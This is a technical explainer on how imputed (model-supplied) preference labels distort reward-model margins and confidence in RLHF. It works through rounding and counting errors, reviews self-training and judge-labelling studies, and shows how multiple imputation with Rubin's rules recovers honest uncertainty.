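# Carrying the uncertainty of imputed preference labels into reward model confidence

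## Reward models and the labels nobody gave

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. The reward should be higher the more people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of fitting language models to human preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, breaks the basic recipe into three steps: train a language model to follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process and mostly covers qualities that no program can check, such as style.

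Reward models learn from preference labels, which record which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now let models fill in many of them. An imputed label is a preference label that a model supplies where no human label exists; machine-learning papers usually call it a pseudo-label. Statisticians have dealt with missing data for decades. Filling each gap once and treating the guess as an observation (single imputation) makes results look too certain, so they usually fill the gaps several times and see how far the results move (multiple imputation). Reward models trained on imputed labels raise the same problem, with millions of labels.

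### From comparisons to rewards

In the standard procedure, which Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, set out, developers draw two answers to one prompt from a language model and a human annotator ranks them. The annotator gives no score. To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that each answer has a hidden reward r, and that

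P(first answer wins) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference r₁ − r₂ is the reward margin. The function σ, the sigmoid, turns any margin into a probability: a margin of 0 gives 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, a margin of 3 gives 95%, and negative margins mirror these. Training then looks for rewards that make the observed choices likely, by minimizing the average over all pairs of

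loss = −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

This is ordinary logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out.

If the two answers in a pair currently have rewards of 2.0 and 1.0, the margin is 1 and the model gives the first answer a 73.1% chance of being preferred. If the annotator chose the first answer, the loss is −log 0.731, or 0.31, and training widens the margin. The gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.269, the probability the model gave to the other outcome. If the annotator chose the second answer, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the margin, with a gradient of magnitude 0.731.

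Suppose developers have 1,000 human labels comparing answers that include a worked example with answers that don't, and people prefer the answer with the example 70% of the time. About 700 labels push the margin up and 300 push it down. These balance when σ(margin) equals 0.7, at a margin of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The fitted margin is therefore the preference rate expressed in log-odds, so anything that distorts the rate in the training data also distorts the margin. Suppose the developers also have 9,000 unlabelled pairs of this type and let a model label them.

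A reward model's scores are meaningful only as margins, the differences between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. In *PerSPL*, Xu, Wei and colleagues (2026) give the example of one prompt whose two answers have rewards of 101 and 100 and another whose answers have rewards of 1 and 0. Both margins are 1, so both pairs have the same predicted probability and the same loss. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the margins unchanged, so the training data cannot determine that constant. Some developers remove it by subtracting the reward of a fixed reference answer, and Mahan and colleagues note that the result is exactly the log-odds that people prefer the new answer to the reference. Because one reward model can score every answer to a prompt 100 higher than another does and still predict the same preferences, a statement of confidence has to be about a margin.

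### What happens to the rewards

Developers use the finished reward model to train a policy, which is the name reinforcement learning gives to the language model under training. The policy produces answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the policy so as to maximize

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy and π_ref is a reference model, typically the language model before this stage. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference model's. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

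This objective has an exact solution. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The odds between two answers therefore change by a factor of e^(margin/β), and the arbitrary constant cancels. With the margin of 0.85 from the example and β = 1, the factor is 7/3, the same as the human odds. With β = 0.1, it is about 4,800. A weak penalty turns a mild human preference into near-certainty, and it magnifies an error in the margin just as much.

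Best-of-n selection uses the reward model without further training. It samples n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. The number of answers can be large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew on pools of 8,192 answers for each of 128 test prompts. If pushed far enough, either method can raise the reward while the quality it is meant to measure falls, which researchers call overoptimization.

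In its ordinary form, neither method accounts for uncertainty. *RewardUQ* (2026) observes that the standard pipeline relies on reward models that return only a point estimate. A margin of 0.85 has the same effect on the policy whether it rests on thousands of human choices or on a model's guesses.

### Where imputed labels come from

The imputer, which supplies the missing labels, can be the reward model itself, an approach known as self-training. In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a model on a small labelled set, had it predict the winner of each unlabelled pair, kept the predictions in which its confidence was at least 0.8, and retrained it on the enlarged set. They repeated this for three rounds. They filtered the predictions because training on all of them would have left the model no better than it began. They used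 hard labels, which name one winner, rather than soft labels, which give the probability that the first answer wins, so training treated a prediction made with 0.81 confidence the same as one made with 0.99.

The method's accuracy was good by the standards of 2024. A version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 68.8 on the benchmark RewardBench when trained on 43,750 labelled pairs, a sixteenth of the data. After three rounds of self-training it scored 84.2, compared with 86.2 for the same model trained on all the original labels. Self-training has since spread to reward models for individual users. Xu and colleagues fit a curve for each user that maps an answer's reward to the probability that the user would favour it. They then label the answers in a shared pool for which that probability is high or low enough, and discard the rest. Labelling single answers instead of pairs requires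 rewards that are comparable across prompts, so they add a penalty that pulls the average reward of each labelled pair towards zero.

A second kind of imputer is a judge, a separate model, usually a language model, that compares the two answers. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, trace the practice to work from 2022 that combined human labels for helpfulness with model-made labels for harmlessness. They say it grew because human annotation is expensive and people find it hard to assess systems that outperform them at a task.

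The best-known product of this approach is UltraFeedback, a dataset that Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) built with GPT-4 as the annotator. They collected 63,967 instructions, had four models from a pool of 17 answer each one, and prompted GPT-4 to score every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. The scores yielded 340,025 pairs, nearly three times as many as the largest human-labelled set in their comparison. Many users work from a simplified version. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes how this version pairs the top-scoring answer with a random one of the other three, which discards the size of the gap between their scores. The training mix in the experiments by He and colleagues included UltraFeedback, so some of the "ground truth" that they hid and then imputed had come from a model.

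Model judges remain common in 2026. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) replaces annotators with a large language model to keep its experiments affordable and repeatable, but states that it does not aim to fully replace human judgment. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a fixed 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the preferences for all 300,000 comparisons.

The largest datasets use a small amount of human labeling to help label a very large pool of pairs. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million pairs from public sources. They started with 80,000 pairs and then processed fewer than a million in a first stage, where human annotators produced "gold" labels and language-model judges produced "silver" ones. Each judge's prompt included up to eight similar pairs with human labels as examples. In this stage, the team trained interim reward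 models on the silver labels and used the gold labels to find the models' mistakes.

The second stage covered all the remaining pairs and used no human annotators. Under one rule, a pair kept its existing label if the best reward model so far gave the labelled winner a probability above 0.5; otherwise the judges decided. Under another, a pair stayed in if its label agreed with a reward model trained only on human-verified data and also with either the judges or the best reward model. The final models trained on 26 million pairs. The seed set and the first stage together held at most about 1.1 million, so at least 95% of the training pairs came from the second stage. The 0.5 threshold is also low, since a label the reward model rated at 51% was kept on the same terms as one it rated at 99%.

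Human-labelled sets are much smaller. *AdaJudge* (2026) trained its reward models on one of them, HelpSteer3. Another comes from Arena, a website where users vote between chatbots' answers. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026), Driss, Frick and colleagues had a model label the Arena pairs a second time.

| Dataset | Pairs | Who or what supplied the labels | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
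| HelpSteer3 | about 40,500 | human raters | *AdaJudge* |
| Arena votes | 155,577 | human users | Driss and colleagues |
| Arena pairs, relabelled | 155,577 | Gemini 3 Flash | Driss and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | GPT-4 | Cui and colleagues |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 training set | 26 million | mostly language models and reward models | Liu and colleagues |

### How good the guesses are

Driss and colleagues prompted Gemini 3 Flash to relabel Arena pairs by naming the better answer, A or B, and its choice matched the human vote 68.12% of the time. They then trained small reward models and tested them on held-out votes about demanding, specialized prompts. A model trained on 45,000 human labels and 110,000 imputed ones, all with equal weight, did no better than one trained on the human labels alone. The mixture did better only when each training example had its own learned weight.

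Other figures vary with the judge and the task. Mahan and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that strong language models agree with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as experts agree with one another. Liu and colleagues measured agreement of 75% on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones for labels from language models alone, 81% and 76% for human annotation alone, and 93% and 84% for their procedure combining the two. In a test on the first round of their pipeline, filtering new pairs with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering them with human annotators raised it by 2.3. The finished pipeline produced an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model. Imputed labels can evidently make a reward model more accurate, but this does not establish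 whether its probabilities can be trusted.

Agreement rates are also hard to interpret. In the running example, 30% of people choose the less popular answer, so even a perfect judge that always named the more popular one would match an individual human label only 70% of the time. An agreement rate of around 68% could come from a judge that errs often or from a good judge on questions that divide people.

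### Two kinds of uncertainty

Those two readings correspond to a standard distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels themselves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains its source: "Two reasonable annotators may disagree." In the example, it is the 70–30 split, which a million more labels would not change. A well-fitted reward model represents this uncertainty as a modest margin.

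Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited data, and more human labels would reduce it. With 1,000 human labels, the developers' estimate of 70% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 73%. If people had labelled all 10,000 pairs, the interval would shrink to about 69% to 71%. The predicted probability is 70% in both cases, so the margin alone cannot show this uncertainty.

In the example, people gave 1,000 of the developers' 10,000 labels, and the other 9,000 were imputed. The Bradley-Terry loss sums 10,000 terms and treats them all alike, as though the narrower interval were correct. How confident should a reward model be when most of its labels are guesses?

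## What is lost when each missing label is filled in once

Suppose the developers first fit a reward model to their 1,000 human labels. For each of the 9,000 unlabelled pairs, this model predicts a 0.7 probability that people would prefer the first answer. The developers must turn each prediction into a label, and doing so only once per pair can cause two errors. Rounding the prediction to a winner distorts the margin. Treating the filled-in label as a real observation makes the margin look more precise than it is, even if the developers don't round.

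### The rounding error

The first answer is more likely to win in every pair, so it gets all 9,000 hard labels. It also has 700 of the human labels, for a total of 9,700 out of 10,000. Training converges where σ(margin) equals the observed share, so the fitted probability is 97% and the margin is log(0.97/0.03), or 3.48. The human labels alone gave a margin of 0.85. If people had labelled the 9,000 pairs, they would have chosen the second answer about 2,700 times, and rounding removes all of those choices.

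The error carries over to the policy. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the first answer by 32, instead of the 2.3 that matches the human preference. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 10¹⁵ instead of about 4,800.

A language model used as a judge can cause the same distortion. Suppose 70% of people prefer the first of two answers. A judge that has learned what most people like will name the first answer every time it is asked which is better. The better a judge is at picking the majority's choice, the further the share of its labels for that answer rises above 70%, toward 100%.

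The problem shows up in the average loss on new human labels, but not in accuracy. Margins of 0.85 and 3.48 pick the same winner, so both models match an individual person's choice 70% of the time. The average loss is 0.61 for the model that predicts 70% and 1.07 for the one that predicts 97%. A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.69, so rounding has left the developers with probabilities that are worse than predicting 50% every time.

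Soft labels remove this error. A soft label of 0.7 contributes the loss

−0.7 log σ(margin) − 0.3 log(1 − σ(margin)),

as if seven-tenths of a person had chosen one answer and three-tenths the other. The 9,000 soft labels add 6,300 to the 700 human choices of the first answer. The total is 7,000 out of 10,000, and the margin stays at 0.85.

### The counting error

The standard error of an estimate is the typical size of its miss if the developers were to repeat the whole data collection. Among n independent human labels, the share p that favours the first answer has variance p(1 − p)/n. A small change in p changes the log-odds by 1/(p(1 − p)) times as much. Squaring that factor and multiplying gives

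variance of the margin = 1 / (n p(1 − p)).

With 1,000 labels and p = 0.7, the variance is 1/210 and the standard error is 0.069. With 10,000 labels, the variance is 1/2,100 and the standard error is 0.022.

Statistical software usually gets the same figure from the curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the margin moves away from its best value. Each pair adds σ(margin)(1 − σ(margin)) to the curvature, here 0.21. This expression does not include the label, so a soft label from a model adds as much apparent evidence as a person's choice, and the software reports 0.022.

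The true standard error is still 0.069, because the soft labels are copies of the first estimate. If another sample of 1,000 people had favoured the first answer 73% of the time, the soft labels would all have been 0.73, and the final margin would have been 0.99. The estimate from 10,000 labels therefore varies exactly as much as the estimate from 1,000. The human labels support a 95% interval of 0.71 to 0.98 for the margin, while the software reports 0.80 to 0.89. Over repeated samples, an interval that narrow would contain the true margin only about 46% of the time.

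Soft labels fix rounding because they can represent disagreement between people. They don't fix the counting error, because a single probability doesn't show how uncertain that probability is. For example, the soft label is 0.7 whether it was estimated from ten people or ten thousand.

Developers can also draw each hard label at random, choosing the first answer with probability 0.7. This keeps the margin near 0.85 on average. The draws add a little noise, which raises the true standard error to 0.072, but the software still reports 0.022. Rubin's rules, which pool the results from several label sets, can recover the missing variance, but only if the developers also redraw the probability for each set to reflect the uncertainty in estimating it from 1,000 labels. If every set uses the same 0.7, pooling adds only the variance from the random draws.

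| Labels used for training | Fitted probability | Margin | Reported standard error | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 human | 70% | 0.85 | 0.069 | 0.069 |
| plus 9,000 rounded | 97% | 3.48 | 0.059 | 0.050, around the wrong value |
| plus 9,000 soft | 70% | 0.85 | 0.022 | 0.069 |
| plus 9,000 drawn at random | about 70% | about 0.85 | 0.022 | 0.072 |

These figures assume that the imputer uses only information from the 1,000 human labels. An outside judge may add information from its own training, so its labels may be useful, but any consistent bias it has will be repeated across all 9,000 imputed labels.

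### Self-training with a confidence threshold

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling (SSRM), a self-training procedure by He and colleagues, shows how these errors can enter a real pipeline. Their model takes a prompt with both answers and returns the probability that the first is better. In each round it makes new predictions for the whole unlabelled pool, and the pairs that pass the 0.8 threshold join the training set with hard labels. Retraining then starts from the original language model, so mistakes pass from one round to the next only through the labels.

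In the run with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the number of supplied labels stayed at 43,750 while the number of imputed labels grew from about 51,000 in the first round to 247,000 in the second and 308,000 in the third. By the third round, 88% of the training labels were imputed, close to the 90% in the running example. The pool of unlabelled pairs had not changed, but the share about which the model was at least 80% confident had risen from about 8% at the start to about 47% at the end.

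Accuracy rose along with confidence. The model's final RewardBench score was 84.2, slightly above the 83.7 it reached when He and colleagues trained it on four times as many true labels and no imputed ones. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma rose from 52.4 to 62.5, compared with 65.8 when trained on every true label. PairRM, an existing 0.4-billion-parameter reward model, rose from 58.0 to 70.1 when trained on imputed labels alone. A small language model also did better when trained on preferences from the self-trained Gemma, scoring 2.29 out of 10 on the benchmark MT-Bench, compared with 1.76 when the preferences came from Gemma before self-training.

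He and colleagues examined calibration only for Gemma. Before self-training, its predictions clustered around 0.5 and were under-confident, meaning the answer it rated likelier won more often than it predicted. After three rounds, its predicted probabilities matched the actual frequencies more closely. This is evidence in favour of the method, but only for a model that began under-confident. Hard labels push confidence up, which helps such a model but would harm one that began well calibrated. They did not plot calibration for Llama 3, which started out much stronger.

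### A threshold on the reward

*Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025) imputes labels for unpaired answers. Its procedure, SSPO, trains the policy directly on preferences, without a separate reward model, and defines an answer's reward as the policy's average log-probability per token, times a constant. From the labelled pairs, SSPO estimates one smooth distribution of rewards for winning answers and another for losing answers, then finds the threshold that would misclassify the fewest answers. It labels an unpaired answer "winner" if its reward is above the threshold and "loser" if it is below, as if the answer had been compared with another whose reward equalled the threshold.

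The rule doesn't treat answers near the threshold as uncertain, so an answer just above it gets the same label as one far above. Lee and colleagues justify the rule with a theorem showing that if the rewards of winners and losers are far enough apart, some threshold separates them all with high probability. This condition is demanding, since a 95% guarantee for 611 labelled pairs requires the average rewards of winners and losers to be about nine standard deviations apart, assuming normal distributions of equal spread. Where people split 70–30, no such gap can exist, because the same kind of answer appears among both winners and losers.

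Training begins with the labelled pairs and gradually shifts weight to the imputed labels, with the weight on the labelled pairs falling towards a floor equal to their share of all examples. At that floor, under the default settings, each imputed label counts half as much as a supplied one, no matter how close its reward was to the threshold. In the experiment with 1% of UltraFeedback, 20,786 imputed labels joined 611 labelled pairs, so the imputed labels' combined weight at the floor was about 17 times that of the labelled pairs.

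The results are strong on the measure Lee and colleagues chose, the rate at which GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answers after a correction for length. With those 611 pairs, SSPO brought the 7-billion-parameter Mistral to 26.7%. The best competing method reached 18.2% on the same data and 19.1% on ten times as much. With Llama 3 and 1% of the data, SSPO and SSRM tied at about 15%. The paper addresses confirmation bias, a model's tendency to reinforce its own mistakes, by showing that the rewards of winners and losers drift apart during training while the threshold stays between them. But over-confidence would also make the rewards drift apart, and neither win rates nor a plot of the rewards can rule it out.

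### Filtering by confidence and by disagreement

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds a second filter, in simulated robot control, where a label records which of two short stretches of movement is better. The procedure first trains three reward models on 100 labels. It then generates new pairs of movements with a learned model of the robot's surroundings and gives each pair a hard label. It adds a pair to the training set only if the three models' average probability for the winner exceeds a threshold (0.85 for walking and running, 0.95 for handling objects) and the standard deviation of their predictions is below 0.05 or 0.08.

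Using both filters together improved the labels modestly. On three object-handling tasks, 87.4% of the labels that passed both were correct, compared with 85.4% of the unfiltered labels. The figure was 86.0% with the confidence filter alone and 85.1% with the disagreement filter alone. Filtering had a larger effect on the reward model. Without it, the model's predictions collapsed into a narrow range, and it did worse than a model trained on the 100 labels alone.

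How much imputed labels improved the policy depended on the learning algorithm. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100, one algorithm averaged 59.4 on the walking and running tasks with 100 supplied labels, 64.4 when filtered imputed labels were added, and 64.5 with 2,000 supplied labels. Another averaged 65.2, 66.4 and 77.9 under the same three conditions. The tests measured the accuracy of labels and rewards and the returns of policies, but not whether predictions made with 90% confidence were right 90% of the time.

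The disagreement between the three models is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which LEASE uses to admit or reject a pair and then discards. An admitted label counts in full. The paper's bound on the reward model's expected loss treats labels in a similar way. One of its terms is

3√(log(2/δ) / (2(n + N))),

where δ is the allowed chance that the bound fails. This term shrinks as imputed labels accumulate, as if they were observations. Another term is the share of wrong imputed labels multiplied by the largest possible loss, and no quantity of imputed labels reduces it. In the running example, with δ = 0.05, adding 9,000 labels cuts the sampling term from 0.13 to 0.04. Rounding makes 30% of those labels wrong, and a wrong label costs at least 0.69, so the other term is at least 0.2.

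### What a confidence threshold does to the margins

A threshold on confidence is a threshold on the size of the margin. A probability of 0.8 corresponds to a margin of 1.39, 0.85 to 1.73 and 0.95 to 2.94. If only pairs above 0.8 are kept, no pair with a margin between −1.39 and 1.39 gets an imputed label. All the evidence about close calls must then come from the human labels, which are a shrinking share of the training set.

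Above the threshold, every label agrees with the sign of the model's current margin, so the model can keep lowering its loss on the imputed pairs by scaling up all its rewards. Only labels that contradict the model raise the loss as the rewards grow. Among 100 pairs whose true preference probability is 0.8, human labels would contradict the model about 20 times, but thresholded labels never do. The human labels and whatever limits the developers place on training therefore have to keep the rewards from growing too large.

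In the running example, a threshold of 0.8 does no damage. The model's confidence is 0.7, so all 9,000 pairs are rejected and the margin stays at 0.85. But the threshold is applied to an estimated probability, which is noisy. Suppose that the pairs cover 100 topics, with 10 human labels and 90 unlabelled pairs in each, and that the model fits a separate probability to each topic. In every topic, people prefer the first answer 70% of the time. By chance, about 38 topics will have at least eight of their ten labels on the first answer. Those topics pass the threshold, and each gains 90 hard labels for the first answer, which raises its fitted probability to 98% or more. The remaining topics gain almost no labels and average about 61%. The topics that pass are those where the model overestimated the preference, and the added labels increase the overestimate, so the model finds a large difference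 between topics where the true preference is the same.

A stricter threshold admits fewer such accidents but also narrows the set of pairs. Liu and colleagues warn that narrowing it too far can make the reward model less accurate, and they attribute their weak results on two of their tasks to training data that covered too little.

### Evidence that self-training harms calibration

Most of the direct evidence comes from image classification, where a model chooses among categories. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (Arazo, Ortego and colleagues, 2019) describes the central mechanism, in which a model trains on its own wrong predictions as labels, becomes more confident in them and is then harder to correct. In the paper's experiments, the model's average certainty on the images it got wrong rose sharply during training.

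Their model used soft labels, but it updated them after every pass through the data, and an added loss term favoured predictions concentrated on one category. Over hundreds of passes, these small shifts towards certainty can have the same effect as rounding the labels.

With 500 labelled images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, plain self-training misclassified 52.4% of the validation images. Mixup, which discourages extreme confidence by training on blends of two images and their labels, cut the error to 32.1%. Guaranteeing at least 16 labelled images in each batch of 100, which gives true labels more weight than their number would, cut it further to 13.7%. With 4,000 labelled images, the error fell from 11.4% to 6.9%, so most of the damage occurred where true labels were scarce.

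Ghosh, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Self Training with Ensemble of Teacher Models*, measured calibration error in each round, meaning the gap between average confidence and accuracy in percentage points. They began with 5,000 labelled images and, over three rounds, enlarged the imputed set to 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 images, always choosing those with the most confident predictions. They compared single models with averages of three models.

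| Model | Accuracy, start | Accuracy, round 3 | Calibration error, start | Calibration error, round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 72.2% | 74.1% | 13.4 | 16.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 67.2% | 73.7% | 5.0 | 9.4 |
| Wide-ResNet-50 | 63.7% | 70.4% | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Average of three, same data | 70.5% | 77.4% | 1.8 | 7.6 |
| Average of three, different subsets | 70.5% | 78.9% | 1.3 | 5.1 |

Accuracy improved in every row, but calibration got worse. Calibration error rose in nearly every round, though EfficientNet-B0 improved between the second and third. With averaging, calibration was much better at the start but still declined. The test was small, using one dataset and no repeated runs. Some of the unlabelled images belonged to none of the ten categories, so any label for them was wrong.

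Accuracy can eventually fall too. In *On the Importance of Calibration in Semi-Supervised Learning*, Loh, Dangovski and colleagues (2022) tracked FixMatch and UDA, two methods that train on predictions above a high confidence threshold. With 400 labels across 100 image categories, both methods learned well at first. But as their confidence kept growing, a rising share of the predicted labels that passed the threshold was wrong, and test accuracy dropped.

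The comparison between the two methods also shows that a soft label's usefulness depends on how good its probability is. FixMatch, which uses hard labels, reached 56.4% accuracy, while UDA, which uses soft labels, reached only 44.0% and had the worse calibration error. But UDA sharpens its soft labels by multiplying their log-odds by 2.5, which would turn the 0.7 of the running example into 0.89. When Loh and colleagues averaged UDA's predictions over several sampled versions of its last layer and nearly removed the sharpening, its accuracy rose to 59.7%, slightly above the 59.0% that FixMatch reached with the same averaging.

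That probability may be too high before any imputation begins. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, proved that plain logistic regression, the method behind the Bradley-Terry loss, is over-confident even when its assumptions hold and labels far outnumber parameters. For normally distributed inputs, the excess confidence is roughly proportional to d/n, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of labels. The proof covers models without regularization (penalties that keep parameters small). The counting error makes this excess look smaller than it is. For a model with 100 parameters and 1,000 human labels, d/n is 0.1. Adding 9,000 soft labels makes it look like 0.01, but doesn't change the fitted model or its excess confidence.

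Bai and colleagues also trained a model on 25,000 images, replaced every label with a random draw from that model's probabilities, and trained a second model on the drawn labels. Both models were over-confident, the second more so. Since the draws were random, rounding cannot explain the result. The experiment tested their theorem under conditions where the model's assumptions hold, and it mixed no true labels with the drawn ones, so it supports the case against self-training only indirectly.

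Image experiments may understate the damage that rounding does to reward models. Most pictures have one correct category, so rounding a correct prediction does no harm, but preferences often have no single correct answer. In the running example, a hard label that names the majority's choice every time is still wrong for 30% of people. However, the only calibration test on a reward model among these findings, for Gemma in SSRM, showed an improvement.

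### When the imputed label is an input

Thresholding inflates the margin in a reward model, where the imputed label is the outcome, but it shrinks the estimated effect in a regression where the label is an input. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) studies regressions of an outcome on group membership when a classifier has guessed who belongs. Suppose the classifier gives half the people a 0.7 chance of belonging and the other half a 0.3 chance. After rounding, the analyst compares a "group" in which 70% belong with a "non-group" in which 30% do. The true shares differ by 0.4, so the estimated effect is 40% of the real one.

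Kurbucz derives a formula for this shrinkage that analysts can apply before they run the regression. In simulations with an uninformative classifier, the estimate kept about 25% of the true effect at a threshold of 0.5. On census data with an accurate classifier, it kept about 92%. Keeping only confident cases could be worse than rounding all of them. A threshold of 0.95 left 57 of 3,000 cases, and the mean squared error was 456 times that of an estimate based on the probabilities themselves (soft labels). On the census data, however, soft labels did worse than hard labels, and a regression on the true labels alone did better than both.

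### The case for pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labelling is meant to improve accuracy, and it often does. Arazo and colleagues combined it with mixup, a minimum number of true labels per batch and two other safeguards against overfitting. With 500 labels, their test error on CIFAR-10 was 8.8%, compared with 37.6% from training on the labelled images alone. Their method beat the leading alternatives of the time on most of their tests. The unlabelled examples in such experiments show which inputs resemble one another, so a confident label on one can help the model with similar ones. The running example leaves out this kind of information.

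Inflated margins can also be harmless. If imputation multiplies every margin by four, best-of-n selection still chooses the same answers, so the inflation matters little to developers who only need a ranking. Developers can undo its effect on policy training by making β four times as large.

Imputation can make the reward model prefer the less popular answer when it inflates some margins and leaves others alone. Suppose people also prefer answers that cite a source 90% of the time, and that this figure comes entirely from human labels. The margin for a citation is then 2.20. One answer has a citation but no worked example, and another has a worked example but no citation. If the two preferences add up, the correct margin favours the cited answer by 1.35, and about 79% of people would choose it. After rounding, the worked example is worth 3.48, so the reward model prefers the answer with the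 worked example by 1.28.

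## Drawing several sets of labels

The 9,000 imputed labels in the running example are guesses, and a different set of guesses would have been just as reasonable. Developers who make only one set can't see how much their result depends on those particular guesses. Multiple imputation makes several sets and uses the spread of the results to measure the uncertainty that the missing labels cause.

The statistician Donald Rubin set out the method in a 1987 book on nonresponse in surveys. *Multiple Imputation* (Murray, 2018) describes its original use, in which a statistical agency publishes several completed copies of a dataset so that outside analysts can get approximately valid standard errors without handling the missing data themselves. Preference data often involve a similar division of labour, because the team that imputes the labels may not be the team that trains on them.

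### Impute, analyse, pool

The analyst makes m completed datasets and runs the same analysis on each. This gives m estimates, each with its own variance (the square of its standard error). Rubin's rules combine them. The pooled estimate is the average of the m estimates, and its variance is

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B.

W, the within-imputation variance, is the average of the m variances that the software reports. It measures the uncertainty that would remain if every label were real, since 10,000 comparisons are only a sample. B, the between-imputation variance, is the variance of the m estimates around their average, and it measures the uncertainty due to the missing labels. The B/m term accounts for the error from using only m sets. According to *Why and when multiple imputation works*, part of Stef van Buuren's textbook *Flexible Imputation of Missing Data*, intervals that omit this term are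 too short.

The share of the variance due to missing labels is

λ = (1 + 1/m)B / T.

The textbook describes values up to 0.2 as modest and 0.5 as high. Above 0.5, the result depends more on the choice of imputer than on the choice of analysis.

Rubin's rules work only if the sets differ by the right amount. Imputation that meets this standard is called proper. Murray reduces the definition to three essential conditions: the pooled estimate must match the one complete data would give, W must match the variance complete data would give, and B must match the actual variance of the pooled estimate. Each condition must hold approximately, on average over the ways labels could have gone missing.

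The condition on B is easy to violate. An imputer fitted to 1,000 human labels would have had slightly different parameters if fitted to another 1,000, so both the parameters and the labels have to vary from set to set. Murray warns that many reasonable-looking methods violate the condition, including one that draws every label from the best-fitting parameters. For each set, a proper method first draws the parameters, then draws the labels given those parameters.

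The usual procedure also assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that whether a pair has a human label depends only on information available to the imputer. This holds if developers choose pairs for annotation randomly or by prompt type, but not if annotators skip comparisons they find too close to call, because whether a label is missing then depends on the preference itself.

### One margin, worked through

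The running example estimates one reward margin. Its uncertainty is easier to work with as information, the reciprocal of variance. At 0.21 per label, the human labels have information I_h = 210 and the imputed labels count as I_u = 1,890. If the imputer learned only from the human labels, each completed set is produced in three steps.

1. The developers draw a margin from a normal distribution centred on the human estimate, 0.85, with variance 1/I_h.
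2. They draw 9,000 labels using the probability that this margin implies. The margin that these labels alone would suggest differs from the drawn one by chance, with variance 1/I_u.
3. They fit the margin to all 10,000 labels. The result is an average of the human estimate and the imputed one, weighted by information, so the imputed one gets a weight of I_u/(I_h + I_u), or 0.9.

For example, if the drawn margin is one standard error above the human estimate, the labels favour the first answer about 71.4% of the time and the fitted margin is about 0.91. If the drawn margin is one standard error below, the figures are 68.5% and 0.78.

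The human estimate is the same in every set, so only the imputed part varies:

B = (I_u/(I_h + I_u))² × (1/I_h + 1/I_u) = I_u / (I_h(I_h + I_u)).

Each set reports the variance W = 1/(I_h + I_u). When m is large, the total is

T = W + B = 1/(I_h + I_u) × (1 + I_u/I_h) = 1/I_h.

I_u cancels, leaving the variance that the human labels alone would give. If the developers skip the first step and draw every set from the fixed margin of 0.85, B loses its 1/I_h term and shrinks to I_u/(I_h + I_u)².

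| How the developers fill in the labels | W | B | Reported standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 0.00048 | not measured | 0.022 |
| Many times, from one fixed imputer | 0.00048 | 0.00043 | 0.030 |
| Many times, redrawing the imputer | 0.00048 | 0.00429 | 0.069 |

The true standard error is about 0.07 in every row. A nominal 95% interval from the fixed imputer would contain the true margin about 61% of the time, not much better than the 46% for a single set of labels.

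With fewer sets, the standard error is larger, about 0.075 for m = 5 and 0.071 for m = 20. The interval widens by more than the standard error does, because a few sets give only a rough estimate of B. Rubin's method accounts for this by using a t-distribution with (m − 1)/λ² degrees of freedom. For m = 5, that is about 4.8, and a typical interval for the margin runs from 0.65 to 1.04. For m = 20, it runs from 0.70 to 0.99, close to the 0.71 to 0.98 from the human labels. Van Buuren's textbook gives 3, 5 and 10 as the traditional choices of m and now recommends more, such as 50.

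A fixed imputer understates the variance more as the share of imputed labels, f, grows. In this model, a single set of labels gives an estimate that is a fraction 1 − f of the true variance, while many sets from a fixed imputer give 1 − f². With many sets, the estimate is 99% of the true variance when 10% of the labels are imputed, 75% when half are, and only 19% when 90% are.

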